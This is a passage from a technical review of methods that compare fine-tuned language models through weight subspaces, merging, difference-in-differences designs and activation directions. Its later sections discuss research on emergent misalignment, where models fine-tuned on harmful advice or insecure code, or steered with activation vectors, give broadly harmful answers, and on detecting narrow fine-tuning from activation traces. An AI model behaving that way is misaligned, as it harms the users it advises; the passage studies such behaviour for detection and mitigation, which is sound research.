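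Keeping only the leading columns of U fixes this. Damirchi and colleagues give no rule for how many to keep, although the pool in their toxicity experiment includes full fine-tunes such as Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Their unique parts weren't empty, so their code presumably truncates somewhere. The cut-off matters as much as the threshold, and nobody can repeat the split without knowing it.

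Keeping too many directions creates sharing by chance. Sergazinov and colleagues use a result from random matrix theory: if two random subspaces each fill a fraction q of a large space, with q below one half, the largest eigenvalue of the product is about

$$4q(1-q)$$

In an output space of 4,096 dimensions, this is only 0.016 for two 16-dimensional subspaces, but it rises to 0.75 for subspaces of 1,024 dimensions and 0.85 for about 1,255. With larger subspaces, even unrelated updates would pass the threshold.

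Sergazinov and colleagues set their threshold by simulating noisy copies of the data to see how far noise pulls the eigenvalues of truly shared directions below 1. They count a direction as shared only if its eigenvalue also exceeds the chance level described above. Their theorems show that the split becomes unreliable when the noise is strong, the rank is high or the individual subspaces lie at a small angle to each other. For fine-tuning, repeating a run with a different seed calibrates the threshold more directly. Two runs on the same dataset differ only by seed noise, so a threshold above their eigenvalues would label that noise as unique.

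### What ends up in the unique part

Like the overlap scores, the method ignores signs. If training on harmful medical advice pushes outputs one way along a direction and training on correct advice pushes them the other way, the method puts both pushes in the shared parts. The unique part of the harmful update then lacks this difference between the datasets, which plain subtraction would have kept.

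Projection doesn't average anything either, so seed noise remains. If 16 of 4,096 output directions are shared and the noise points in random directions, projection removes about 0.4% of the noise's energy and leaves the rest in the unique part. In the earlier example, where a single run's update is 80% noise, 10% shared and 10% specific, only about 11% of the unique part's energy is specific to the dataset. LoRA noise can end up in both the shared and unique parts, because different seeds may write to the same output directions.

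Adding a run to the pool can shrink the shared part, as in the earlier example of digits and satellite images. In the toxicity experiment, adding a model can instead shrink the unique part, because Damirchi and colleagues iteratively removed what the toxic update shared with the other models.

### The evidence for the method

Only one of the experiments by Damirchi and colleagues has a known right answer. They generated two matrices with 100 shared directions and ran the method on them. Without noise, it recovered all 100. With moderate noise (a standard deviation below 0.4), the recovered directions were on average less than 30° from the true ones. The method can therefore find a shared subspace when there is one, but 30° is a large error, and two directions 30° apart would fail the method's own threshold. The experiment also doesn't show whether real fine-tunes are built from an exactly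 shared subspace plus noise.

The toxicity experiment comes closest to an identification test on a real model. Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic examples from one of two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They compared the update with public fine-tunes of the same model on material such as physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire, then subtracted only the unique part of the toxic update from the original model. As a comparison, they used Model Surgery, an earlier method that edits selected rows of the weight matrices.

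| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Minus the whole toxic update | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Minus its unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The reported 47% reduction in toxicity on ToxiGen is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original level. Subtracting only the unique part of the update removed more toxicity than subtracting the whole update and did less damage to other abilities, as expected if the split works.

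Other explanations are possible. The unique part is shorter than the whole update, and Damirchi and colleagues tried subtracting it at up to about five times its own size, so the two subtractions may differ in both strength and content. Removing random directions instead of the shared ones would test whether the choice of directions matters. The pool also lacks a control run on harmless text from the same collections, as does Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Finally, the pool includes two "uncensored" chat models, whose updates, like the toxic one, may make a model more likely to write offensive text. If so, the method would have removed some of what it was meant to isolate.

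Damirchi and colleagues chose the threshold using the same trade-off. At higher thresholds, other abilities fell sharply as the researchers subtracted more, and at 0.8 more toxicity remained. Larger pools also gave a better balance than a pool of two chat models. These are sensible ways to tune an editing tool, but they don't show where the shared content ends.

Damirchi and colleagues tested whether shared parts carry over to new tasks. They took updates from CLIP image classifiers, left out the one for a target dataset, and fitted coefficients for the others on the target's training images. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 58.3% with whole updates, 55.3% with only the unique parts and 61.5% with only the shared parts. The first two figures are comparable because each update gets one coefficient in both cases. The three-point loss suggests that the shared parts contained something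 useful for other datasets. The 61.5% figure had an advantage, because every pair of updates supplies a shared part, so there are many more coefficients to fit.

A smaller test on digits shows how much the "unique" part of an update depends on which other updates are in the pool. The unique part of an update for photographed house numbers, relative to an update for traffic signs, improved handwritten digit recognition about as much as the whole update did. So the unique part still contained digit recognition, which the traffic-sign update didn't fully share. On blurred handwritten digits, the unique part made the model worse, while the shared part helped.

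The results on merging eight image tasks are much weaker evidence for identification. Damirchi and colleagues fitted a coefficient for each original update and for the shared component of each pair. Average accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.6% for task arithmetic. For AdaMerging, which sets the coefficients by making the merged model more confident on unlabelled images, it rose from 80.1% to 82.5% when each layer had its own coefficients. But eight updates have 28 pairs, so the method weighted 36 vectors instead of 8. Some of the gain could come from the extra coefficients alone, and a control with 28 arbitrary combinations of the updates would show how much.

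For image generation, Damirchi and colleagues mixed four style updates, three for animation and one for pixel art. Adding the whole updates produced degraded pictures without the visible pixels of pixel art, whereas adding only the unique parts preserved all the styles. Their only evidence is sample pictures. The whole updates also add up to a larger change than the unique parts do, so a useful comparison would scale the whole updates down to the same total length.

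### Common directions from the summed updates

Marczak and colleagues define the common subspace differently. They add all the updates together and take the leading directions of the sum. Their simpler method, Iso-C, only flattens the sum's singular values, as described in the previous section. *Iso-CTS* also reserves room for individual tasks:

1. Keep the leading 80% of the sum's directions as the common subspace.
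2. Remove from each task's update whatever lies along the common output directions, and take the leading directions of what remains.
3. Put these task-specific directions in place of the sum's weakest 20%.
4. Adjust the combined set so that all its directions are at right angles, and give each the same singular value.

With 20 tasks and a layer with 768 directions, about 614 directions are common and each task gets 7 of its own. The table shows average accuracy for a mid-sized CLIP model.

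| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 75.4 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Iso-C | 90.6 | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| Iso-CTS | 91.1 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 94.6 | 92.8 | 93.2 |

Flattening provides most of the improvement. The task-specific directions add only half a point for 8 tasks but 2.8 points for 20, probably because a larger set is more likely to include tasks whose directions are weak in the sum.

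This method can label a direction "common" even if some tasks don't use it, because even a sum of unrelated updates has leading directions. An update much larger than the others could account for almost all of the common subspace. Damirchi and colleagues' test is stricter in this respect because it requires a direction to be close to every column space.

The choice of boundary between common and specific directions also hardly affects accuracy. In the 20-task test, any common share between 50% and 90% gave an accuracy within half a point of the best. This is convenient for merging, but it means researchers can't use accuracy to determine which directions are really shared.

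Merging can improve without splitting the updates if it corrects the strength of the directions that several tasks use. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, point out that summing updates counts these directions repeatedly. If eight updates make the same change along one direction, the sum makes that change eight times. They measure this excess for each direction of the merged update and scale down that direction's singular value without changing the direction. This improved task arithmetic by 13.0%. Over-counting may also explain why Damirchi and colleagues gained from giving shared components their own coefficients, since a negative coefficient can cancel the excess.

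*Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (Wang, Zou and Li, November 2026) repairs some faults of both designs. Its method finds one set of perpendicular input directions for all the updates, so no update comes first. It scores each direction by how strongly each update responds to it. A direction is common if the responses are of similar size, and unique if one or a few updates dominate. The threshold between the two comes from a dip in the distribution of scores. Each update's common and unique parts are perpendicular and add up exactly to the original update.

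Treating the two parts separately improved 42 of 44 combinations of model and merging method. This is strong evidence for separating them when merging, but Wang and colleagues don't assume that their unique directions encode features exclusive to one task. Their score compares only the size of the responses. An input would still count as shared if two updates responded to it equally strongly but changed the output in opposite directions.

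### Merging public language models

Most of these successes involve updates for clearly separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging on fine-tunes with overlapping or conflicting aims. They collected 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and scored the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat the model they started from.

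When all 12 models were merged, task arithmetic beat the starting model by an average of 1.0 point. Iso-C fell 5.4 points below the starting model, and TSV-Merge, which keeps each update's leading directions and makes them perpendicular across tasks, fell 2.4 points below it. The losses generally grew with the number of models merged. Subspace Boosting, which raises the weaker singular values of a merged update, increased task arithmetic's gain only slightly, to 1.1 points. The study did not include Iso-CTS.

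Hitit and colleagues argue that subspace methods need coherent tasks, and that an arbitrary collection of fine-tunes may have no stable common subspace. A simpler explanation for part of the result is the size of the weight changes. Their version of task arithmetic averages the updates, which are nearly at right angles to each other, so the merged model stays close to the starting one. Iso-C moved the weights several times further. When Hitit and colleagues summed the updates in task arithmetic instead of averaging them, its accuracy also dropped quickly as they increased the strength. They fixed Iso-C's strength at 1, whereas Marczak and colleagues tuned it on validation data and needed lower values when merging more tasks. The comparison shows that Iso-C is risky without tuning, but it doesn't show that its directions are wrong.

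A further experiment gives some support to the argument about coherent tasks. Hitit and colleagues took three mathematics fine-tunes and three medical ones for each of the two Qwen models. For the larger model, merging all six worked about as well in each subject as merging only that subject's three, with every method. For the smaller model, the gap was larger with Iso-C. But these merges used six models instead of twelve, and different benchmarks, so the clearer division between tasks may not be the only reason they went better.

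## Differencing activations across models and prompts

Comparing weights gives one result for each pair of fine-tuned models. Activations also vary with the prompt, so comparing them can show whether a treatment run and a control run differ more on some prompts than on others. A model trained on bad medical advice might differ from its control on every prompt, or only when someone asks about their health.

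### A design from economics

Difference-in-differences, the calculation behind the earlier interactions between datasets, estimates an effect by subtracting one change from another. Suppose one region raises its minimum wage and a neighbouring region does not, and over the next year employment grows by 2% in the first and 5% in the second. The method estimates that the wage rise reduced employment growth by 3 percentage points, which the first region's figure alone would not show.

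The estimate is right only if employment in the two regions would have grown by the same amount without the wage rise. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. They can't observe it directly, so they usually check whether employment in the two regions moved together in earlier years. The regions' employment levels may differ, because the subtraction removes any constant gap.

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues used this design in 2024 to measure how much better a language model predicts a text because it trained on that text. Let Y_c(g) be the average log-probability, at checkpoint c, of the texts the model trained on at step g. Let Y_c(∞) be the same average for texts it never trained on. Their estimate is

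$$\big[Y_c(g) - Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[Y_c(\infty) - Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big]$$

The first bracket is the model's improvement on the training texts since just before it saw them. The second is its improvement over the same period on unseen texts, which reflects its general progress.

Comparing the two sets of texts only at checkpoint c would require them to be equally difficult on average. They may differ, for example, if a developer removes duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap in difficulty. In addition to parallel trends, it assumes *no anticipation*, meaning that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

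Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. Larger models memorised texts more strongly and for longer. Memorisation also depended on the learning rate and on when in training a text appeared.

### Two models and two kinds of prompt

For two fine-tuned models, the second difference has to run over prompts, because the base model cancels on any single prompt just as it does in the weights. Let T and C be average readings from the treatment and control runs. The *target* prompts are those on which the dataset should matter, and the *neutral* prompts are those on which it should not. The double difference is

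$$\big[T(\text{target}) - C(\text{target})\big] - \big[T(\text{neutral}) - C(\text{neutral})\big]$$

A reading can be a behaviour score or a *projected activation*, which is the dot product of the model's activation with a fixed direction of length 1. All the activations compared must come from the same layer and token position. It's best to read the residual stream after a whole block, meaning an attention layer and an MLP (a layer that processes each token separately). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that the MLP's output in a Llama model was only 40 to 70% as large as the block's full output. A reading of the MLP output alone would miss changes that reach the residual stream through attention.

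Suppose the direction represents harmful advice, the target prompts are medical questions, and the neutral prompts are gardening questions. The following readings are invented.

| | Neutral prompts | Target prompts | Target minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control run | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Treatment run | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Treatment minus control | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The treatment run scores 0.8 higher than the control on gardening questions and 1.4 higher on medical ones. The double difference is 0.6.

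To see what this number measures, split the gap between the runs on a prompt p into an effect of the data, s(p), and a nuisance term, n(p). The nuisance term covers seed noise and any unintended difference in the training recipe. The double difference is then

$$\big[s(\text{target}) - s(\text{neutral})\big] + \big[n(\text{target}) - n(\text{neutral})\big]$$

The difference-in-differences estimate equals the data's effect on target prompts only if two assumptions hold. The nuisance term must be the same on target and neutral prompts (parallel trends), and the data must have no effect on neutral prompts. The second assumption replaces the memorisation study's assumption of no anticipation, which is easy to accept because a model can't learn from a text before seeing it. The replacement is harder to accept, because training on medical advice can easily change how a model answers questions about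 gardening.

If the two runs differ only in their data, and the 0.8 persists when averaged over enough seeds, then the data caused it. The effect on medical questions is then the full 1.4, and the double difference, by subtracting the 0.8, leaves only 43% of it. Economists need the second subtraction because they can't rerun the year, but fine-tuning researchers can rerun the training, so the simple gap between treatment and control estimates the effect.

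The double difference measures only how much more the data changed the model on target prompts than on neutral ones. It is the right measure for a claim that a model gives bad advice specifically about medicine. It is a poor measure of emergent misalignment, because it would be zero if the dataset made the model equally harmful on every subject.

The second subtraction helps more when the runs are poorly matched, or when there are few seeds. Suppose every reading has a seed variance of σ², and a run's noise on neutral prompts has a correlation of ρ with its noise on target prompts. With independent runs, the gap on target prompts has a variance of 2σ² and the double difference has a variance of

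$$4\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The double difference is less noisy than the simple gap if ρ is above 0.5, and at ρ = 0.9 its variance is a fifth as large. But the subtraction also removes any effect the data has equally on both kinds of prompt, so a study should report the gap on each kind of prompt as well as the double difference.

### Traces of the training data on unrelated text

Truly neutral prompts may be hard to find. The model whose activations carried traces of its financial training data on unrelated text was one of 33 model organisms that Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. These organisms came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

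- 20 trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as bad tips for baking cakes
- 6 trained on harmful medical, financial or extreme-sports advice
- 6 trained to play a game in which they give hints about a secret word
- 1 trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

The *Activation Difference Lens* runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts, without using the fine-tuning data. It takes the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, then averages over the texts to get one vector for each position.

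Minder and colleagues interpreted these vectors in two main ways. *Patchscope* inserts a scaled vector into a prompt of repeated words, which makes the model more likely to output words for what the vector represents. *Steering* adds a scaled vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it responds to ordinary requests. They used an automated search to find the largest scale at which the text stayed coherent.

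At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the type of organism and the model. For the cat-loving model, the relevant tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the steered version of that model was prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its output included "cozy cat coffee".

To test how useful this information is, Minder and colleagues gave it to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had trained on. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

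| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2, the agent only had to identify the topic for a false-fact model, and either the topic or the bad advice for a harmful-advice model. Higher grades required details, such as the specific false claims. The activation differences therefore reveal the topic of the training data much more reliably than its specific content.

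The trace is strong enough to detect even when the comparison includes a much larger change to the model. For five false facts in each of two models, Minder and colleagues used the base model from before chat training, instead of the original chat model, as the point of comparison. The difference then included everything chat training had changed, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly. The trace also extends beyond the first five tokens, although later positions generally carry less information.

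These experiments subtract only the original model, so they don't show which features of a dataset distinguish it from a close control. Training on *correct* medical advice would probably leave a medical trace too. Running that model and the one trained on harmful advice on the same unrelated texts, then subtracting one model's average activations from the other's, would cancel what the two traces share. Any direction that remained would be a better candidate for what the harmful answers taught. A generic effect of fine-tuning can't explain the traces, though, because they point to cats in one model and cakes in another.

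### Why the trace appears everywhere

Minder and colleagues suggest that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text in front of it. They tested this by removing the trace. Let δ be an average difference vector and P the projection onto it. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

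$$P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

This intervention restores the original model's activation along δ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It was applied to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned on false facts.

The replacement made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, which fits the overfitting explanation. For comparison, Minder and colleagues made the same replacement along differences between pairs of the original model's own activations, and this generally had little effect. These differences are a stricter baseline than random directions, which later layers may largely ignore.

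The Gemma result on ordinary text was unclear because removing the trace and replacing activations along the comparison directions both made prediction slightly worse. Fine-tuning had moved this model's activations so far that restoring the original values in almost any direction was disruptive. On the fine-tuning documents, removing the trace still had a much larger effect than the baseline.

If overfitting causes the trace, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken it, because a model that constantly represents cakes would be worse at predicting that text. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even the smallest addition greatly reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was never above 2. With twice as much web text as false-fact documents, steered output was hardly closer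 to the training documents than normal output was, though some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

Mixing in other text can also weaken what the model learns. In the Llama model, the smallest amount of added text removed the trace but also made the model accept the false facts less. The Qwen and Gemma models still accepted the false facts nearly as well while the trace faded. A missing trace therefore doesn't show that a model learned nothing.

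The neutral gap in a double difference depends on the training mixture as well as on the dataset's content. With a purely medical dataset, the gap on gardening questions may be large, and subtracting it would remove much of the dataset's effect. Mixing the same medical examples with ordinary chat might leave a small neutral gap and a larger double difference, even if the model gave equally bad medical advice. Double differences from two studies are therefore comparable only if their datasets contain similar proportions of unrelated text.

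### The part that is constant across inputs

How much of a model's new behaviour depends on a change that is the same for every input? Gröger and colleagues tested this on nine other behaviours as well as the 17 tasks described earlier. In symbols, their split of the activation difference for input x into an average and a remainder is

$$F(x) = \bar{F} + \tilde{F}(x)$$

The remainder averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes and the energies add exactly:

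$$\mathbb{E}\lVert F(x)\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar{F}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde{F}(x)\rVert^2$$

The energy share of 83% and the average cosine of 0.91 quoted earlier for the tasks measure almost the same thing. If all the differences have equal length, the energy share is the square of the average cosine, and 0.91² is about 0.83. By the same rule, the cosine of 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights corresponds to an energy share of about 71%, so training may account for little of the 83%.

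The effect on behaviour is more informative. For an input activation z with average μ, a LoRA with update ΔW adds

$$\Delta W z = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(z-\mu)$$

Gröger and colleagues kept only the first term, or only the second, in every matrix the LoRA changed. The table shows how much of the improvement over the base model remained.

| What the LoRA learned | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
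|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks with labelled answers | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
| A letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| A lookup table of arbitrary words | 64% | 19% |

For the labelled tasks, the two percentages add up to 146%. Unlike shares of energy, shares of performance need not add up to 100%, because either part alone may be enough to produce a correct answer. Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice question needs a push of 1.0 to overtake the wrong ones. If the constant part supplies 1.2 and the other part 1.1, the model answers correctly with either, so each part alone keeps 100% of the gain.

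The overlap is itself a double difference. The base model has 0% of the gain, the two parts alone have 85% and 61%, and both together have 100%. The interaction is

$$100 - 85 - 61 + 0 = -46$$

The constant part adds 85 points to the base model but only 39 points to a model that already has the varying part. Both figures are correct, but they measure the effect from different starting points. Averaging them to get 62% is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't measure how much the constant part caused.

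The lookup table has the opposite interaction. Its percentages add up to only 83%, so the remaining 17% of the gain appears only when both parts are present. Assigning that 17% to either part would be equally arbitrary.

The 39-point figure also depends on how one removes the constant part. Gröger and colleagues estimated μ at the last token of the prompt and subtracted it at every token, and the models kept 61% of the gain. The models kept 84% when they subtracted separate averages for the last token and the earlier ones, and 75% when they removed everything along the constant direction. Subtracting the last-token vector from earlier tokens may do extra damage, because the LoRA adds something different there. By these other methods, the constant part would contribute 16 or 25 points to an otherwise complete model.

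For full fine-tuning, the constant part held 81% of the energy in the activation differences. Gröger and colleagues did not run the keep-or-remove test on these models, because full fine-tuning changes every weight and its effect doesn't split in the same way. They did run it on updates to the same matrices as the LoRAs but without the limit on rank. There, the constant part held more of the energy of what the update added on the traits and transformations than it did for LoRA (95% compared with about 90%), but it preserved less of the gain on the traits (69% compared with 87%). The 81% for full fine-tuning therefore can't be read as a share of behaviour.

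### Constant does not mean generic

A change that appears on every input may be part of what fine-tuning teaches rather than a side effect. Gröger and colleagues tested a related idea by training *shift adapters*, which add one fixed vector per layer to every input and leave all the weights unchanged. These matched LoRA on the 17 tasks, averaging 74.6% accuracy compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the base models.

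The vectors were specific to their tasks. Each raised accuracy on its own task by an average of 12.4 points but lowered accuracy on the other 16 by 0.4 points, the same as a random vector of equal length. The constant part of a trained LoRA pointed in a similar direction to the shift adapter for the same task, with an average cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly activates abilities the base model already has. The arbitrary mappings complicate this conclusion because the base model can't know the answers in advance. In the lookup task, the first letter of the input determines which of 26 unrelated words is correct. A shift adapter trained directly on such a task still learned it, and on larger tables one could answer about 200 entries.

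A fixed vector can store a lookup table because the base model's later layers combine it with different inputs. Gröger and colleagues argue that the base model supplies the ability to look something up and the vector supplies the entries. Adapters trained on only 8 of the 26 letters fit this account. They answered 28% of prompts correctly for the letters they were trained on and 0.1% for the others. The entries are new information from the dataset, even though the vector that holds them is constant. If the base model could already do the lookup, it doesn't follow that it already contained the entries.

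These results show what a double difference can lose. Suppose the treatment and control runs feed the same activation z into one linear layer. The gap between their outputs is (ΔW_T − ΔW_C)z, and the double difference is

$$(\Delta W_T - \Delta W_C)(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{neutral}})$$

The subtraction removes whatever the updates add in response to features common to both prompts. If the target and neutral prompts came from the same task and had the same average activation, the constant part would cancel completely. But Gröger and colleagues averaged only over inputs from one task, and unrelated prompts have a different average. Part of their constant component could therefore survive a comparison between medical and gardening questions, though the traces on unrelated text suggest that some of it would cancel.

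### When parallel trends fail

A double difference can also be large when the data had no special effect on the target prompts. One cause is normalisation. Most language models divide the residual stream by its root-mean-square size before each attention layer and MLP, so the same added vector has less influence when the residual stream is large. In the worked example, adding the same vector at an earlier layer could produce later gaps of 0.8 on neutral prompts and 1.4 on target prompts if the residual stream were 1.75 times as large on the neutral ones. The double difference of 0.6 would then reflect only the sizes of the activations.

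This problem also arises in ordinary cases. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in the standard block design used by 16 of their 18 models, no change to the attention weights can shift the block's output by the same non-zero vector for every input. Even if attention adds a constant, the effect of that constant on the following MLP varies with the input. Parallel trends can therefore hold only approximately for changes to the attention weights.

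One can check this by adding a fixed vector to the control model at an earlier layer and adjusting its size until the reading on neutral prompts rises by 0.8. If the reading on target prompts then rises by about 1.4, the model's later layers can explain the double difference without any special effect of the data. Comparing activation sizes and matching the prompts for length, format and token position also helps. The first few tokens need particular care because their activations are often abnormally large. Minder and colleagues left out the first three when calculating a typical activation size.

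Saturation can distort the double difference when a reading is near its limit. Suppose training adds 1 to the log-odds of a harmful answer on every prompt. If the control's rate is 50% on neutral prompts and 95% on target prompts, training raises these rates to 73% and 98%. The double difference is −20 percentage points, as though the data mattered less on target prompts, but it is zero in log-odds.

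Researchers can calculate behaviour scores on both scales and avoid prompts where the control is near 0% or 100%. If the sign depends on the scale, the evidence doesn't support a claim about which prompts changed more. For activations, they can apply a fraction λ of each update, giving weights W₀ + λτ, and plot the reading as λ goes from 0 to 1. A curve that flattens on only one kind of prompt suggests saturation.

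Updates of different sizes can create a double difference even when both datasets taught the same thing. Suppose the base model's readings in the worked example were 0.7 on neutral prompts and 1.2 on target prompts. The control run would then have raised them by 0.8 and 1.4, and the treatment run by 1.6 and 2.8. The double difference would still be 0.6, even though the treatment run would have made the same change as the control run, only twice as strongly.

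Detecting this requires the base model, even though it cancels from the double difference. A direct check is to double the control update and measure its readings again, but doubling the update may not double its effect. Adila and colleagues derive how small changes to an MLP's weights affect its output and show that the error in a linear approximation grows with the square of the change, so twice the update can mean roughly four times the error. Comparing checkpoints at which the two runs have moved equally far from the base model avoids such a large extrapolation, though it means comparing different amounts of training.

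Finally, the prompts may resemble the control data. Suppose the control run trained on encyclopedia articles and the neutral prompts are also encyclopedic. If that training lowered the control's neutral reading from 1.5 to 1.2, the neutral gap would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 and the double difference would halve to 0.3, even though the treatment model had not changed. Target prompts can have the same problem. For example, a control trained on correct medical answers may change more on medical questions than on gardening ones.

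Comparing the control run with the base model on each set of prompts shows where the control changed. Repeating the comparison with a second control dataset and several sets of neutral prompts shows whether the result depends on a particular dataset or set of prompts. If the control was trained on correct medical answers, a change on medical questions is part of the intended comparison, so the aim is to identify it, not necessarily eliminate it.

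Just as economists check earlier years, one can replace the treatment run with another control run that differs only in its seed and recalculate the double difference. Four control runs give six pairs, though these aren't independent. Their double differences should scatter around zero, and a treatment result of 0.6 means little if control pairs often give 0.5. One can also replace the target prompts with a second neutral set. A large result would then suggest that the double difference responds to ordinary variation between prompts as well as to the subject of the training data.

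## Comparing activation directions across fine-tunes

A double difference compares one treatment dataset with one control. Researchers can also fine-tune on many datasets and look for an activation direction that all the resulting models share. Emergent misalignment suits this approach because fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or insecure code can produce similar misbehaviour. A shared direction might represent misalignment, or something else the datasets have in common, such as their format.

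### Extracting a direction

The usual method starts from a set of questions, each with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer. The fine-tuned model reads both, and the researcher averages its activations over the tokens of each answer. For N questions, the direction at layer l is

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{h}^{\text{misaligned}}_{i,l} - \bar{h}^{\text{aligned}}_{i,l}\right)$$

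where each h̄ is an average activation. Haseeb and Tahir use this formula with 50 questions. Averaging over many pairs cancels accidental differences, such as a dog that appears in only one answer, but it keeps every systematic one. If the misaligned answers tend to be blunter or shorter, the direction includes bluntness or brevity. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that theirs may encode content or style, and so they use it to trace where a change comes from, not to measure misalignment.

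The source of the answers also matters. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model generated all 50 pairs, and the same pairs were used to compute directions in their financial and sports models. Directions computed from the same text will be similar even if the models learned nothing in common from fine-tuning, because much of each direction comes from the text itself. Computing the direction in the base model as well would show how much. Using each model's own answers avoids this problem, but the directions can then partly reflect the topic, for example if the financial model's misaligned answers often mention money.

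Researchers use the word "direction" for at least three different subtractions.

| Direction | Calculation | What else it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contrast | Misaligned answers minus aligned answers, in one fine-tuned model | Style, length, topic and source of the answers |
| Fine-tuning shift | Fine-tuned model minus base model, on the same text | Topic and format of the training data, and effects of fine-tuning in general |
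| Prompt contrast | One system prompt minus another, before the same answer, in one model | Wording and length of the system prompts |

### The claim that fine-tunes converge

In 2025 Soligo and colleagues claimed that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on one misalignment direction. According to Li and colleagues, the directions in that study had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir report that Soligo and colleagues also used such directions to suppress misalignment across models.

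A cosine of 0.8 is too high to be due to chance, but random directions are a weak comparison for fine-tunes that share a base model, a training recipe and a text format.

Nadaf used random LoRAs as a stricter baseline. The fine-tuning shifts of three 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, had the agreement of 0.90 described earlier, against 0.11 for random LoRAs. Agreement between the trained models ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 over 24 layers. Random LoRAs show how much agreement the method creates by itself, but they are untrained. A LoRA trained on good advice might also agree closely with those trained on harmful advice, and Nadaf did not include one in this comparison.

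Nadaf also tested whether the sharing extends to behaviour. Training on financial advice raised the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to medical questions by 51 nats, while training on medical advice raised it on financial questions by only 11. This transfer may be partly generic, because Nadaf's benign mixture of four domains also raised the preference for misaligned answers on general questions, by 38 nats.

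Steering experiments also don't establish whether different datasets teach the same direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors from five narrow datasets each made Qwen3.5-27B misbehave across several categories of test. The five vectors could be nearly the same, or they could cause misbehaviour through separate mechanisms. The steered model also gave harmful answers to requests that the fine-tuned model refused, so steering can produce behaviour that training on the data did not.

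The claim is also about fine-tunes of a single base model. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers insecure code in four families of small models. The directions had specific effects within each model. Directions translated from one family to another still changed behaviour in 6 of 12 cases, but the effect was no longer specific to the misalignment direction.

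### Personas before fine-tuning

Fine-tunes might converge because the base model already contains a structure that they all use. Nadaf looked for one with prompt contrasts in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The steps were:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads that answer after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless, and again after one describing the writer as carefully cautious.
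3. Subtracting its average activations on the answer in the two readings gives one difference vector per layer.
4. Twelve prompts and 24 layers give 288 vectors for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), and the four main directions of these vectors form that domain's *persona subspace*.

The answer's tokens are identical in both readings, so the difference must come from the system prompts. These differ in the character they describe, but also in wording and sometimes in length.

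Nadaf repeated the procedure with style contrasts, such as formal versus casual, and topic contrasts. The overlaps in the table are calculated with the same formula as Mode Subspace Overlap, so a value of 1 would mean identical subspaces.

| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Typical angle between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 45° |
| Style | 0.801 | 25° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° |
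| Random subspaces | 0.00078 | close to 90° |

The persona overlap is 657 times the chance level, and the topic overlap is nearly 600 times, even though the topic contrasts have nothing to do with recklessness. Most of the excess over chance therefore seems to come with any contrast between system prompts in this set-up, so the size of the persona overlap alone is not strong evidence of a shared persona.

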